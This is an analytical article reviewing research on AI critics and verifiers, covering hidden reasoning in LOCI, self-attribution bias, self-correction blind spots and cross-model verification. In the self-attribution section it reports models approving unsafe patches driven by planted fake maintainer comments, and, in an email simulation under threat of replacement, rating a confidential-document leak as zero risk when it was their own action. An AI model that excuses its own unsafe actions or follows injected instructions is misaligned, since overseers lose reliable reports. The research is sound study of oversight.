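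It does support restarting after a critical flaw, as Aletheia does, provided the generator no longer sees the failed attempt. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to begin again whenever it judged a draft incorrect. Its accuracy when given a wrong draft rose on all four sets of competition problems, in one case from 17.5% to 40.6%, but stayed below its accuracy with no draft. The model also became worse at using correct drafts.

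## LOCI: a critic that sees the evidence but not the explanation

The Aletheia results don't show whether hiding the generator's reasoning makes a verifier more accurate. LOCI, a system that Google DeepMind published in August 2026, allows a more direct test, though with images instead of proofs. LOCI answers questions about small details in large, crowded pictures. A generator called the locator cuts out parts of the picture, and a critic decides whether these crops contain enough information to answer the question. Both are the same model, with different prompts and inputs and no extra training.

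In each turn, the locator writes and runs Python code that produces up to four crops. The critic receives the question and the crops but none of the locator's text. According to Bousselham and colleagues, it also receives the full image, although the prompt they published lists only the question and the crops. If the crops are insufficient, the critic describes what is missing. The locator then searches again, with access to its earlier code and the critic's feedback. Once the critic approves, or after ten turns, the locator answers the question.

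One question asks for the color of a person's handbag. When asked directly, Gemini 2.5 Pro called it "unequivocally white," mistaking the person's shirt for the bag. In LOCI, the locator's first crops were unfocused, and it also described the object in the person's hand as white, though it noted that the object didn't look like a handbag. The critic replied that the crops showed the wrong object and told the locator to find the person first, then crop the handbag. The next crop showed the white shirt and a bag over the person's right shoulder, and the locator correctly answered that the bag was yellow.

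### A direct test of hidden reasoning

The main experiments use V*, a benchmark of 191 questions about small details. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 98.2% of the questions correctly when given the correct crops from the dataset, so nearly all of its errors come from looking in the wrong place. The table shows its accuracy when it had to find the details itself.

| Setup | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 83.8 |
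| Locator alone | 89.2 |
| Locator with a critic that sees the crops and the locator's text | 87.2 |
| Locator with a critic that sees only the crops | 92.7 |

The last two rows use the same weights and loop, and differ only in whether the critic reads the locator's text. Hiding the text raised accuracy by 5.5 points. The full system differs from the locator alone in several ways, because adding a critic also adds model calls, advice and further rounds of search.

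Even the one-factor comparison does not isolate the effect of persuasion, because the locator's text also makes the critic's prompt longer. A control with neutral text of the same length would separate the two effects. Bousselham and colleagues also measured only the final answers. They do not report how often each critic approved insufficient crops, so the evidence that the text makes the critic lenient comes from individual examples.

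### How the locator persuades the critic

In one example, the locator had to find a broom and a blue folding chair. Its first four crops showed irrelevant parts of the picture. By the fourth turn, the critic had moved from general advice to exact coordinates for a new crop, but the coordinates were wrong and the crop showed only pavement. The locator still wrote that the crop was successful and clearly showed a blue folded chair, and the critic accepted it. When the critic saw only the crops, it rejected those that missed the objects until the locator found both.

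Another question is about the color of a trash can that is hard to find. The locator cropped a green background object, called the crop "perfect" and described the trash can as dark green. The critic that read this text approved the crop in the second turn, and the system answered "green." The critic that saw only crops rejected them for eight turns, then directed the locator to a dark object on a path at the far right. The locator then gave the correct answer, black or dark gray.

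This success is partly due to answer leakage, though. Two turns before the breakthrough, the critic told the locator that the object was "a dark cylinder," which reveals much of the answer to a question about color. As with Critic-V, the critic was helping to solve the problem as well as judging the work.

Hiding the text does not help when the crop itself is misleading. For a question about a pillar box, the locator cropped a different dark, box-shaped object next to a telephone booth. The critic also mistook it for the pillar box and ended the search.

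The critic also rejects many good crops. In a separate test, Bousselham and colleagues gave it the correct crops mixed with three random ones from elsewhere in the picture. It rejected every crop in 34% of cases. When it had to choose at least one, 99.5% of its choices were correct. This strictness does little harm in LOCI because the system can usually search again after a mistaken rejection. A mistaken approval is worse because it ends the search with a wrong answer.

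### A difference of about ten questions

On 191 questions, 5.5 percentage points is a difference of about ten questions. If the two versions had answered separate random samples of questions, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.872 × 0.128 / 191 + 0.927 × 0.073 / 191) ≈ 0.031

or 3.1 points. The 95% confidence interval would then run from about −0.5 to 11.5 points, which just includes zero.

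This calculation probably overstates the uncertainty, since both versions answered the same questions. A paired test uses only the questions that one version got right and the other got wrong. If hiding the text fixed ten answers and spoiled none, a split that uneven would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time. With 15 fixed and five spoiled, the figure would be about 4%, and with 20 fixed and ten spoiled, about 10%. Bousselham and colleagues do not report the split, so the result is promising, but the gain could shrink considerably if the experiment were repeated. The two-point drop from the locator alone to the critic that reads its text is only about four questions, too few to show that such a critic is worse than none.

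The appendix adds two harder sets of questions and a second model, Qwen3-VL. These sets contain only questions that Gemini 2.5 Pro got wrong when given a shrunken version of the image. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Setup | V* | HR-Bench (Hard) | MME-RealWorld (Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | Direct prompting | 80.1 | 60.8 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | Locator alone | 86.9 | 68.4 | 33.2 |
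| Qwen3-VL | Locator and critic | 92.2 | 71.8 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Direct prompting | 83.8 | 69.5 | 38.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Locator alone | 89.2 | 74.2 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Locator and critic | 92.7 | 75.9 | 39.1 |

Adding the critic raised accuracy in all six cases, by 1.7 to 5.3 points. The critic never read the locator's text in these runs, so the results support using a critic but don't show whether to hide the text from it. The evidence for hiding it comes from one model on one benchmark.

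### Spending the same budget in other ways

To control for extra compute, Bousselham and colleagues compared LOCI with a majority vote and several other ways of using more tokens. All results are for Gemini 2.5 Pro on V*, and "code" means the model could crop the image.

| Method | Code | Average tokens | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | No | 330 | 83.8 |
| *Self-Refine* | No | 4,188 | 81.5 |
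| Majority vote over 10 answers | No | 3,632 | 84.3 |
| *Self-Refine* | Yes | 4,201 | 85.2 |
| Locate, verify and answer in one conversation | Yes | 4,117 | 85.9 |
| Best of 10, chosen by a judge | Yes | 36,310 | 89.0 |
| Majority vote over 10 answers | Yes | 4,281 | 89.7 |
| LOCI | Yes | 3,690 | 92.7 |

Criticizing its own answers without being able to zoom in made the model slightly worse. The majority vote with crops came closest to LOCI, three points or about six questions behind. Choosing the best of ten answers used almost ten times as many tokens as LOCI and still scored lower. The judge in that method read each candidate's reasoning, so it could be swayed in the same way as the critic that read the locator's text.

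Locating, verifying and answering in one conversation follows the same steps as LOCI but scored 6.8 points lower. It differs from LOCI in more than one way, because a single agent does both jobs in one context and sees its own reasoning when it checks the crops. In the earlier ablation, a separate critic that read the locator's text scored 87.2%, only 1.3 points above the single conversation. Hiding that text from the critic added the other 5.5 points. This suggests that a separate call helps little if the critic still reads the locator's explanation, although 1.3 points is only two or three questions.

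Much of the critic's value seems to come from directing new searches. It raised accuracy by 3.5 points when paired with a locator that could search again, but by 0.7 points when an ordinary object detector supplied a fixed set of crops and the critic could only choose among them.

The token counts are less reliable than the accuracies. Bousselham and colleagues report an average of 9,500 tokens for the locator alone in one table and 950 in another. They say they couldn't count Gemini's tokens and used Qwen3-VL's instead, yet the same counts for direct prompting and LOCI appear in the comparison of Gemini runs. They also chose four crops per turn because accuracy on V* leveled off there, which may give LOCI a small advantage over methods they did not tune on the same questions.

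### When the text is the evidence

A critic can see a handbag in a crop without reading the locator's explanation. In a proof, the evidence can't be separated from the explanation, because the argument is what the critic must judge, so even Aletheia's verifier has to read it.

Problems with a short final answer fall in between, since a judge can assess the answer with or without the reasoning behind it. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) compares the two conditions. One test used 70 right and 70 wrong answers that the small model Qwen3-8B gave to competition math problems. The table shows how often four of the judges made each kind of error.

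| Judge | Wrong answers accepted: answer only → with reasoning | Right answers rejected: answer only → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34% → 87% | 6% → 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% → 70% | 20% → 3% |
| GPT-4o | 1% → 9% | 7% → 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% → 54% | 3% → 21% |

When Qwen3-14B read the reasoning, it accepted almost everything, and its overall accuracy fell from 80.0% to 56.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became stricter, but its accuracy barely changed. Llama-3.1-8B became more accurate. So hiding the reasoning helps some judges but removes information that is useful to others.

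The effect of showing a judge the reasoning also depends on the quality of the generator. On a set of factual questions, reading Qwen3-8B's reasoning raised the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdicts from 75.8% to 84.0%. With answers from the stronger DeepSeek-V3.1, reading the reasoning lowered it from 90.0% to 55.8%. A better model apparently writes more convincing arguments for its wrong answers, so hiding the reasoning would become more useful as generators improve. However, Tu and colleagues had the judges give a verdict without thinking first, and a verifier that works through the problem might be misled less often by a fluent argument. None of these tests involved proofs.

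Some text tasks do have evidence outside the answer. *MARCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions from a set of documents. One call to the model writes a response, and a second turns its claims into questions with answers. A third call, the checker, answers those questions from the documents without seeing the response or the claimed answers. If the response states that sales rose by 12%, for example, the checker might be asked only "By what percentage did sales rise?" Training penalizes the whole response if any claimed answer disagrees with the checker's. This is close to LOCI's design, with documents in place of crops. The question can still carry over an error from the response. If sales actually fell by 12%, the checker might overlook the word "rise" and answer "12%", which would confirm the false claim.

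For derivations, a designer can at least limit how much of the argument the critic reads. In *Solver Agent* (2026), a system for calculations in theoretical physics, the verifier of a single step receives only that step and the full text of the earlier results it depends on. The verifier has its own computational tools, so it can recompute the result instead of following the original calculation. A designer could show only the claimed result, but then the critic's failure to derive it would not prove the step wrong. Hiding more can also remove evidence the critic needs, as in some agent tasks where the record of the work shows what the agent did.

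### Hiding the critic's own advice

Another possible explanation for the folding-chair example is that the critic approved the pavement because the locator had used the coordinates the critic gave it. Hiding the locator's text would not remove this bias if the critic could still see its own earlier advice. LOCI's critic apparently could, since its feedback in the trash can example referred to an earlier instruction to ignore a person.

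*Guided Verifier* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to avoid this problem. A generator solves math problems that include images, and a verifier comments after every step. The verifier sees the image, the question and all the generator's reasoning so far, but none of its own previous comments. The generator sees only the latest comment. This design is almost the reverse of LOCI's, because it shows the critic the explanation and hides the critic's own advice. Sun and colleagues argue that a verifier that remembered its advice might approve a step because it followed that advice, even if the step contradicted the image.

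LOCI reports only a brief test of leaving out earlier verifier comments. Accuracy peaked at 75% without them and at 70% and 71% in two variants that included them. The verifier also wrote less without them, averaging 327 tokens late in training, compared with 391 in one variant. But the paper doesn't specify which questions were used or whether the variants showed the old comments to the verifier or to the generator. Comparing the peaks of several training curves is also a weak test, since one curve may peak higher by chance. The result is consistent with the paper's explanation but does not show that the verifier became less biased.

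The separation is also incomplete because the generator's reasoning can reveal the hidden advice. In two published examples, the generator thanks the verifier for its correction before continuing, and the verifier then reads that text.

Another example shows how reading the explanation can mislead a critic. The generator was asked how many baseballs are in four buckets, and the correct answer is 20. It stated that each bucket held six. The verifier confirmed this number and told the generator to multiply it by four, so the final answer was 24. A critic that had to count the balls before reading the generator's claim might have caught the mistake, unless it miscounted them in the same way.

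## Reviewing in the same conversation or in a fresh one

Aletheia and LOCI give their critics a fresh context, but both also change other things, so their results do not isolate the effect of the fresh context. A more direct test has one model judge the same output twice, once in the conversation that produced it and once in a new one. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) ran this test on ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models often rated an output as more correct or less risky when the conversation presented it as their own earlier work. Experiments in which models look for errors or consider a correction have found much smaller effects or none.

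### Three ways to ask for a rating

In the same-turn format, the model writes an output and rates it within one response. In the previous-turn format, the output appears as the model's earlier message, and the user then asks for a rating. In the baseline format, a user message presents the output in a fresh context, by default without naming its author.

Two of the tests involved code. For code correctness, the models wrote patches (changes to a program) for real software issues from the SWE-bench benchmark and rated each patch for correctness. The benchmark's own tests showed which patches worked. For code risk, Khullar and colleagues planted comments disguised as notes from the software's maintainers that encouraged insecure changes. They kept only patches that followed this advice, so every patch was unsafe. The models then rated each patch's risk or decided whether to approve it.

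The computer-use tests included 200 prepared situations, half of which involved phishing or scam emails. In a separate simulation, the model handled company email under threat of replacement and could leak confidential documents.

The main measure for code correctness was the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If a model rates three working patches 9, 8 and 7, and two broken ones 5 and 3, the AUROC is 1 because every working patch outranks every broken one. If it rates the broken patches two points higher, at 7 and 5, one of the six pairs becomes a tie and the AUROC falls to 5.5/6 ≈ 0.92. Raising all five original ratings by one point would leave the AUROC at 1, because the order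 would stay the same.

| Author of the patches | Format | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The rater itself | Fresh context | 0.99 |
| The rater itself | Previous turn | 0.92 |
| The rater itself | Same turn | 0.89 |
| Another model | Previous turn | 0.99 |
| Another model | Same turn | 0.99 |

In the same-turn format, the model ranked a broken patch above a working one in about 11% of pairs, compared with 1% in a fresh context. This happened mainly because the same-turn format raised the ratings of broken patches more than those of working ones.

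The paper is inconsistent about which model gave these ratings. According to a figure caption, GPT-5 wrote all the patches and rated them itself, and the ratings by another model came from Claude Sonnet 4. But in the main text's comparison of the last four rows, the rater is Claude Sonnet 4. In either case, the baseline of 0.99 in the first row is for a model rating its own patches, so the first three rows differ only in format. If the caption is right, the last two rows come from a different rater, and some of their advantage could be due to that model's ability. A baseline of 0.99 is also very high for a model that only reads a patch, which suggests most of the broken patches were easy to recognize.

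Decisions changed along with ratings. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch when the conversation presented the patch as the model's own work. In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a document leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context but 0 when the leak appeared as the model's own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

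Khullar and colleagues varied how many tokens Claude Sonnet 4 could use to think about code risk and found no consistent change in the bias.

### Why ready-made examples overstate a self-reviewer's quality

A developer might test a self-reviewer by collecting a fixed set of good and bad outputs, inserting each one into a conversation as the model's earlier message, and asking for a rating. These outputs usually come from people or other models, and the bias toward high ratings is much weaker on them. When Khullar and colleagues paired each rater with each author, the inflated ratings occurred mostly when a model rated its own work.

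On one set of prepared texts about ethical dilemmas, the average effect reversed for seven of the ten models, which judged a text more harshly when the conversation presented it as their own. Across all ten models, the shifts ranged from 0.74 points in the model's favor for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 2.42 points against it for Gemma 3 27B. The prepared computer-use situations were an exception, because ratings became more lenient there even though the models had not produced the actions.

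Suppose a developer plans to have a model review its own patches but tests it on another model's. Broken patches rarely score above 6 in the test, so the developer decides to approve everything rated 7 or higher. In use, the model rates its own broken patches a point or two higher, so many more of them pass than the developer could have expected from the test.

The same model separated the same patches almost perfectly in a fresh context, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the drop in AUROC. In the medical image experiment mentioned earlier, by contrast, models accepted their own errors even in a fresh context. Khullar and colleagues infer that the models recognize their own output in some way. But recognition alone doesn't make them lenient, since they rated their own patches accurately when a user presented them.

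The experiments used short, simple conversations. In long agent tasks, the bias could be stronger or weaker, particularly when software summarizes earlier parts of the conversation.

### Authorship or position in the conversation

Simply telling a model that it wrote something has little effect on its rating. Khullar and colleagues showed models unsafe patches in a fresh context and attributed them to the rater, to another model or to nobody. Each model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point out of 10 across these attributions.

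A statement about authorship can matter more when it attributes an answer already in the conversation to another model. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked the small model Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city and then let it reconsider, sometimes with advice. It changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. In a similar experiment, they told the model that the first answer came from another model. It then changed the answer 31.3% of the time when it was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible, so seeing the answer no longer made the model less likely to change it.

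Changing an answer more often is not necessarily an improvement, but the model's confidence also suggests a bias. When the model received no advice, seeing its own answer gave it no new information, yet made it overconfident by about 21 percentage points on average. Its confidence was almost perfectly calibrated when the answer was hidden.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested position directly by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own response. In the simplest example, the text states that 1 + 1 is 3. When the error is in the user's message, the model answers in a new turn. When it is in the model's response, the model continues from there. Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

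blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's response) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer in 80% of cases when the user makes the error and in 28% when the error is in its own response, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80 = 65%. The average blind spot across 14 open-weight models without reasoning training was 64.5%. The models could correct these errors, since they did so when the user made them.

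Training data seems to be a major cause of the blind spot. In several datasets used for ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the typical example contains no words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two collections of reasoning traces, the median numbers of these words per example are 30 and 170. Tsui fine-tuned a model on 5,306 such traces, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average without any training.

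Reasoning models had a small or even negative blind spot. For example, a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model based on Llama solved 91.6% of grade-school math problems after an error in its own response and 88.9% after the same error in the user's message. For current models, the blind spot is therefore weaker evidence for reviewing in a fresh context than the 64.5% suggests.

The figure also depends on inserted errors. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected and put them in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to recognize the rest, in which case a new conversation would not help.

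Unlike Tsui, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) asked the model to check its work. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, they inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's thinking and told the model to audit its reasoning. In other versions, they also repeated the claim word for word as a user's message, a tool's output or a note in the system's memory. They kept the rest of the conversation, so these versions changed where the claim appeared without giving the model a fresh context.

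Repeating the claim in one of these places made the model explicitly reject it 23 to 93 percentage points more often, and the gain was significant in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. On math, Qwen2.5-72B rejected the claim in 16.7% of cases with the audit instruction alone and in 70.0% when a memory note repeated the claim. Repeating the claim inside the model's thinking raised the rejection rate by only 6.7 points, so the reminder itself explains little of the gain.

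However, the accuracy of the final answers hardly changed. The models often recalculated the right value without mentioning the wrong one. This does little harm when a model is solving a problem, but a critic has to report the error. Each combination had only 30 problems, all chosen because the model had first left the error uncorrected. Models that already reported most errors gained less, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 rejected the claim every time in every position.

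### Looking for planted errors

A rating is a single number, but many users want a list of mistakes. Song (March 2026) reported in *Cross-Context Review* that Claude Opus 4.6 produced better lists in a fresh session than in the session that produced the work, but a later correction removed most of that advantage.

The experiment used 30 Korean-language pieces by the same model: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in total. A program matched the reviewers' findings to these errors and calculated precision (the share of findings that matched a planted error), recall (the share of planted errors found) and the F1 score, which combines the two. Each kind of review ran three times on every piece. The table shows the corrected results in percent.

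| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, work only | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Same session | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| Fresh session, work and original request | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| Same session, second review | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |

The first version of the paper tested only the first of the three runs, in which the fresh session scored 37.2% and the same session 25.7%. In the second run, the same session scored higher, 28.6% to 25.0%. When Song audited the records, 92% of the descriptions in the third same-session run appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song could not confirm that they were real model output and excluded the run. The remaining difference of 1.5 points is not significant (p = 0.26), though the difference would have been significant with the excluded run.

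Reviews in a fresh session that also showed the original request scored lower than reviews in the same session, although Song did not test this difference. This result is hard to explain if the benefit comes from the new session itself.

The fresh-session review significantly outperformed a second review in the same session (p = 0.004). Song concludes that a second review is better done in a fresh session, but the fresh-session review was a first review. The published prompts for the second review also included an instruction to focus on parts the model had not mentioned before. This may have steered the model away from errors it had already reported, which would lower its score in any session.

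Other problems make even the corrected figures uncertain. The records contain no raw model output for any of these reviews. The matching program compared the reviews' wording with Korean descriptions, but many of the fresh-session reviews were in English, while most others were in Korean. The program also counted a real but unplanted error as a false alarm, and it could credit a finding just for naming the right line.

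### A fresh session or a second model

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, gave the same 30 pieces to three models from other companies. GPT-5.4, which also saw the original request, scored an F1 of 32.3%. This was not significantly higher than the 28.6% Claude scored in a fresh session without the request. Without the request, GPT-5.4 scored 32.1%. A different model did not always score higher than Claude, since the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0% with the request and 27.0% without it.

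The two stronger reviewers found partly different errors. In the first run, Claude found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both found. Together they found

56 + 64 − 35 = 85

or 56.7% of the errors. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 64 errors, or 42.7%. Both approaches used two reviews, and the gap of 14 points was significant (p = 0.006).

The gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the stronger reviewer rather than from using different models. On the 29 pieces for which all the reviews succeeded, one review by each model found 82 of 145 errors and two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76, a difference that was not significant. The main comparison also used a favorable run. Across all runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%.

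The best reviewer also depended on the kind of work. Claude's fresh reviews had a higher F1 than those of GPT-5.4 with the request on code (40.7% against 37.2%), but a much lower one on tutorials (24.5% against 42.1%). Song did not test these differences for significance. Another check, on published results from older models, found an advantage of only 0.5 points for a mixed pair, with a confidence interval that included zero.

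Reviewing in a fresh session did not clearly change which errors Claude found. On average, a fresh review and a same-session review shared 59.9% of the errors that either found, about as much as two reviews of the same kind did. Claude's fresh reviews overlapped less with GPT-5.4's, at 46.1%.

### Accepting a correction

A model that overrates its own work might also resist correcting it. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested this with instructions that a program can check, such as writing in capital letters or avoiding commas. They collected drafts that broke an instruction and, for each draft, found one small edit that fixed the problem without breaking another instruction. The model that had written the draft then decided, in the same conversation, whether to accept the edit. A model from a different family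 also decided whether to accept it, but in a fresh context. Neither model was told that the program had approved the edit.

Across 85 drafts by four models, the authors rejected 15.3% of the valid edits and the fresh models rejected 20.4%. This 5.1-point gap is the opposite of what we would expect if authors defended their work, but the 95% confidence interval includes zero, ranging from fresh models rejecting 12.9 points more to 2.7 points fewer. When authors rejected an edit, they almost always claimed that it was flawed. One objected that adding a required name would spoil a limerick's rhyme scheme. In only one of the 39 rejections did the author simply prefer the original.

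However, the fresh judge was always a different model, so the comparison also changed the weights. The four author models had similar rejection rates, from 13.7% to 17.5%, while the fresh models' rates ranged from 8.8% to 43.6% depending on whose drafts they judged. The gap may therefore reflect the fresh models' strictness more than authorship. Guey and Bougault chose mid-tier models because stronger ones rarely break such simple instructions.

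An experiment by Kumaran and colleagues suggests that a model may overrate its own answer until someone objects, and then give way too easily. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer and received advice contradicting it, its confidence in that answer fell about 2.6 times as much as the advice's stated reliability justified. When the answer was visible, the ratio was still about 2, after adjusting for the boost in confidence from seeing it.

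In practice, a self-reviewer has to find a fault before anyone can propose a correction. Guey and Bougault's test skips this first step. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examines ten agents that check their own work on command-line tasks. On average, the agents noticed 61.4% of their wrong solutions and repaired 49.4% of those they noticed. Of the errors they reported, 92.7% were real.

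### What could reconcile these results

The difference between rating and revising probably explains part of the disagreement. A model can rate its work without examining any particular fault, but when it considers an edit, it has a specific change to compare with the instruction. Accepting a good edit is therefore weak evidence that the model would have rated its faulty draft fairly.

The source of the errors may also matter. In Song's experiment, Claude had written the original work, but the errors came from separate sessions, so the model had not made them while doing the task. If self-attribution bias is strongest for a model's own output, tests with planted errors could understate the value of a fresh session. Tsui and Chen et al. found large effects with planted errors, but they measured whether a model spontaneously corrects or explicitly names a mistake. The effects were also small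 or absent in several reasoning models.

Bias may depend on whether the reviewer can determine the answer on its own. Subjective judgments, such as a risk score out of 10 with no fixed meaning, leave more room for bias than checkable ones, such as whether a text contains a comma. But ratings of code correctness were also biased, even though correctness has an objective answer. Khullar and colleagues' raters judged the patches without test results, whereas Guey and Bougault's models could check most instructions by reading the text.

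The old conversation may also include reasoning that persuades the reviewer regardless of who wrote it. Tu and colleagues found that nearly all their judges were more likely to reject an answer when true but irrelevant statements interrupted the reasoning behind it, which suggests that smooth reasoning is itself persuasive.

A conversation can also contain pressure from a user. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) describes models that adopted a false claim after a user insisted on it. Asking a model to verify the facts in the same conversation restored its original performance in only 3 of 14 combinations of model and dataset, while deleting the conversation restored it in all 14. The fresh context helped, but it removed the user's false claim as well as the model's own statements.

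Some conversations contain information that the reviewer needs. *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (2026) tested whether clearing a misleading dialogue helps agents recover after a correction. The agents made 57 of 120 decisions correctly in a fresh context and 62 of 120 with the dialogue still in view. The difference was not significant after adjustment for multiple comparisons, but the result does not support the expectation that starting over helps. The old dialogue may have helped the agents keep track of the task even though parts of it were misleading.

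## Judging with a different model

A new call to the same model starts without the old conversation but has the same gaps in knowledge, so it may misunderstand a problem the same way the generator did, while a model with different weights might not. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on 37 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Verifiers judged their own answers, answers by other models in their family, and answers by models from other families.

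The nine benchmarks covered math, logic puzzles, Sudoku, matrix multiplication, everyday knowledge and academic subjects. The verifier always worked in a fresh context. It received the question and answer, reasoned step by step, and returned a verdict. It had no separate evidence, so the comparison mainly tests the effect of separate weights.

### Verifier gain

Suppose a system asks the generator for new answers until the verifier accepts one. With enough attempts, the accuracy of the accepted answers approaches the verifier's precision. Lu and colleagues therefore measure the benefit of a verifier as

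verifier gain = precision − generator's accuracy

Let p be the generator's accuracy, t the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and f its false acceptance rate. Then

precision = p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

If a generator is right 60% of the time and a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, then out of 100 answers the verifier accepts 54 right and 12 wrong. Its precision is 54/66 ≈ 0.82, a gain of 0.22 over the generator's accuracy. If the verifier instead accepts 70% of wrong answers, it lets through 28 of them, so precision falls to 54/82 ≈ 0.66 and the gain to 0.06. A verifier that accepted 90% of both right and wrong answers would have no gain.

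The gain also depends on the generator. If the generator is right 90% of the time, then out of 100 answers the better of these two verifiers accepts 81 right ones and 3 wrong ones. Its precision is 0.96, but its gain is only 0.06 because accuracy had little room to rise. A small gain can mean either a lenient verifier or a strong generator.

To check the measure, Lu and colleagues ran the loop with 144 generator-verifier pairs, allowing up to ten attempts per problem. Verifier gain predicted the actual improvement, and did so better with ten attempts than with three.

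### Self, family and stranger

Gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when a model from another family checked them. Models that solved more problems were more accurate verifiers overall. But they were more likely than weaker models to accept wrong answers from themselves or their family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. The reasoning models, Qwen3 and models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. The older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models gained somewhat more.

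Lu and colleagues also measured how similar two models' solutions were by converting each solution into a vector that represents its content and comparing the vectors for the same problems. Across 108 pairs of models from different families, verifiers accepted more wrong answers from generators whose solutions resembled their own, and the gain from verification was smaller. Within families, verifiers also accepted more wrong answers as similarity rose, but the gains were too small to show a clear trend.

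Reasoning training widened the gap between self-verification and verification across model families. Lu and colleagues compared the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 base models with versions that had gone through further training, including GRPO. Training improved problem-solving accuracy by an average of 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. It also raised the false acceptance rate in self-verification and reduced the gain from it, while the gain from cross-family verification increased, especially for Qwen3.

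Verification also helped more on math and logic problems than on factual questions. A verifier can check a finished Sudoku against the rules without solving the puzzle itself, but it can check a factual answer only if it already has the correct information.

### Why checking oneself adds so little

These results may arise because models go easy on their own work or, as Lu and colleagues suggest, because reasoning models already check themselves while solving a problem, which leaves little for a second check to find. To test their explanation, they searched the outputs for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check." At least one appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

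This fits the small gains, but a keyword search can't distinguish a useful check from the mere confirmation that Kang and colleagues often found.

Differences in ability could also explain much of the pattern, as they could in *RiddleBench*. A strong model errs on problems that are hard for it, while weaker models from other families also fail on easier ones. Reasoning training would widen this difference even if it created no bias.

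A fairer comparison would give the same wrong answers to several equally capable verifiers, one of which had written them. *Verification Mirage* came closer to this with statistical adjustments, after which models still accepted their own errors more readily.

Using a second model can also seem more beneficial than it is if that model is a better verifier. *PROVE* (2026) describes a method for detecting wrong answers to medical image questions. Its AUROC was 0.726 when models verified their own answers and 0.821 when GPT-5.4 verified them. But GPT-5.4 reached 0.801 on its own answers, while the other models reached only 0.642 to 0.648 on theirs. Much of the improvement probably came from using a better verifier rather than a separate one.

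In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote candidate solutions, and either DeepSeek-V3.2 itself or a panel of models from other families selected among them. The panel's consensus did better on all seven benchmarks. This supports using other models as judges, but a panel also combines several judgments, so the test does not isolate the effect of different weights.

### Is self-preference real?

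If models favor their own answers, that is another reason to use a different model as the critic. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reports that models rated their own texts above others that people considered equally good. The preference was stronger in models that were better at recognizing their own writing, which suggests that recognition might cause the preference.

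However, a simple count of how often a judge prefers its own answers also reflects how good those answers are. In *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own response to one from Llama-3.1-70B in 52.3% of cases. Llama, judging the same pairs, chose Qwen's response only 50.0% of the time, so Qwen seemed to favor itself. But a panel of three other models chose Qwen's response in 54.5% of cases, so by that standard Qwen had slightly underrated its own responses.

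Chen and colleagues subtract the panel's figure from the judge's to estimate the judge's bias toward its own answers. The estimate was 41.7 points for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model but only 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter version. Reasoning models also showed some bias, with 4.8 points for a DeepSeek-R1 model distilled into Qwen2.5-32B and 0.6 for QwQ-32B. The panel is an imperfect standard, since it agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 test cases.

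Such a panel is unnecessary for tasks with known answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports that stronger models preferred their own answers more often, mostly because those answers were right. Some harmful preference for wrong answers remained, particularly on problems the judge had failed to solve.

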